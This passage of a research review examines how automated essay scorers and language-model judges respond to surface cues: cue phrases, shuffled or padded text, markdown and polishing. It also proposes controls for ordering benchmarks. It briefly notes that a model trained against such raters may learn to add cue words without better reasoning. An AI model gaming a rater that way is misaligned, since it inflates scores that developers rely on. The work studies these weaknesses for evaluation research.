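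Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, tested e-rater, an early scoring program, by inviting people to write essays that would fool it. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite this work as evidence that phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis" could have an outsized effect on a score. Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, built a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features that scoring programs reward, and several scoring programs gave these essays high scores. The testing company ETS has since added warnings to e-rater that flag such essays, but detecting one kind of incoherent essay doesn't mean that the program can follow an argument.

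Neural scorers had a similar weakness. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two of them kept 85 per cent of their agreement with human graders when given only the 20 to 40 per cent of words that most affected their scores, even though those words formed a "word-soup" with no argument to follow.

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) compared scorers on 1,100 essays from the TOEFL test of English. In one version of the essays, the researchers misspelled 30 per cent of the words in half of each essay's sentences. In another, they shuffled all the sentences. The BERT-like models had been trained on 9,900 graded essays, while the others scored the essays zero-shot. Weighted kappa measures agreement, and score changes are in points on a scale from 1 to 5.

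| Scorer | Agreement with human grades | Change after misspelling | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | −0.92 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | −0.79 | −0.02 |
| DeBERTa | 0.74 | −0.92 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | −0.76 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | −0.56 | −0.19 |

The three scorers that agreed best with human graders gave nearly the same scores after the essays were shuffled. They could match human grades without using order because students don't hand in shuffled essays, and spelling and vocabulary predict most grades well enough. Shuffling also leaves every "however" and "therefore" in the text, so a program that counted them would give the same score. Wang and colleagues didn't have people grade the shuffled essays, so it isn't clear how far the scores should have fallen.

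A model can agree closely with human graders and still be sensitive to order. After training on about 400 TOEFL essays, GPT-3.5 agreed with human graders roughly as well as BERT did, and Wang and colleagues report that it stayed sensitive to the changes they made.

Other studies disagree about how closely language models match human graders. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Llama models not trained for grading agreed only weakly with human grades and were too generous to short or underdeveloped essays. But in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), language models graded Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. Agreement on ordinary essays doesn't show whether the grades would stay accurate if students began writing to get high scores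 from the program.

Walsh and Ivan tested this more directly on a GPT-5-based system that scores short test answers about teamwork and other professional skills. They work for the company that administers the test. They added different kinds of text to the end of each of 545 answers.

| Added text | Mean score (1 to 5) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
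| A sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" | 3.28 | 0.16 |

(The effect size is the change relative to how much the scores vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small.)

Padding therefore didn't help, and repeating an answer lowered its score. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan cite *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025), in which duplicating an essay raised the score a fine-tuned DeBERTa gave it by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The stock sentence about respect raised scores slightly, but it is also relevant to handling a conflict, so it doesn't test signposting alone. The system was also designed to ignore the quality of the writing, and a program that grades essays for their organisation might react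 much more strongly to "firstly" and "in conclusion".

### Rating the writing of other models

Developers often use one language model to rate another's writing because human ratings are slow and expensive. If the rater rewards cue words such as "moreover" regardless of content, training a model to get higher ratings may make it use more of them without connecting its ideas any better.

The closest evidence concerns layout. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five language models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five chose markdown in 73 to 97 per cent of a sample of 30 pairs, whereas two people chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. Lorch counts headings and numbering as signals, so these four models preferred something very like signposting. The human sample is tiny, but the gap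 is large for most of the models.

Such experiments need human ratings because an added phrase may improve or spoil a text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added markers, such as appeals to authority, to answers without changing anything else. Language models gave the altered answers lower scores, but three graduate students considered the versions equivalent, with average ratings such as 2.94 and 2.97 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. The models were therefore reacting to markers that made no difference to these readers.

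Rewording can also raise scores. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a language model polished research papers by human authors without changing their content, and language models acting as reviewers then gave the papers higher scores. Polishing changes many features at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from connectives. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes the frequency of words such as "thus" and "however" among the features it uses to compare human and model ratings, but counting these words can't isolate their effect, because answers with more reasoning also tend to need more of them.

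Model raters can also miss breaks in content. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) had three readers and Claude Opus 5 rate the coherence of text in which the subject sometimes changed abruptly. The readers gave the uninterrupted text 7.7 and the interrupted versions 5.7 to 6.3, but Opus 5 did not give lower ratings for the changes of subject. Overall, its ratings still agreed moderately with the readers' average (rank correlation 0.52), about as well as the readers agreed with one another.

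None of these studies adds only order words or connectives to a text and compares how people and a current language model rate the result. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Numbering helped Lorch and Chen's readers to recall a text, so some rise in the ratings would be justified, and only the excess would count as bias:

excess = (model's rating with signposts − without) − (readers' rating with signposts − without).

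If the signposts raised the model's ratings by 0.5 standard deviations and the readers' by 0.2, the excess would be 0.3. The experiment would also need a harmless rewrite as a control, because any change to the wording can shift a score. In their 2026 study of generated text, Liu and colleagues used a suitably strict control, comparing each damaging change with the most heavily rewritten of their harmless paraphrases.

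### What an ordering benchmark should report

Researchers should report scores for the same texts with and without order words, because an overall score can hide a heavy dependence on these words in the texts that contain them. They should also report how many texts contain them. If a fifth of the 377 NIPS abstracts did, a score for those 75 or so texts would be uncertain by about 11 points either way, so a larger collection would be better.

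A cue-only baseline shows how much of the score a model could get without the content. Training this baseline would be safer than asking a language model to guess, because GPT-5.1's results depended so much on the request.

Human scores on the same items show what a good result would be. If careful readers restore the original order of only 65 per cent of the abstracts, a model that restores 60 per cent is close to the practical limit, and many of its errors may be orders that readers would accept. People should also do the task with the order words removed, to check that the content is enough to determine the order.

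Researchers should report results separately for each text length, because the mix of lengths can determine the overall score. Suppose a model restores 90 per cent of three-sentence texts and 20 per cent of eight-sentence texts. It will score 62 per cent on a collection where 60 per cent of the texts have three sentences and the rest have eight, but 34 per cent on one where only 20 per cent have three sentences.

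Finally, a benchmark should include texts that can't have been in the models' training data, since a model may otherwise have memorized the original order. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private for this purpose. Abstracts written after a model's training ended would also work, but many researchers now use language models to polish their writing, and a model may order an abstract more accurately if a similar model helped to write it.
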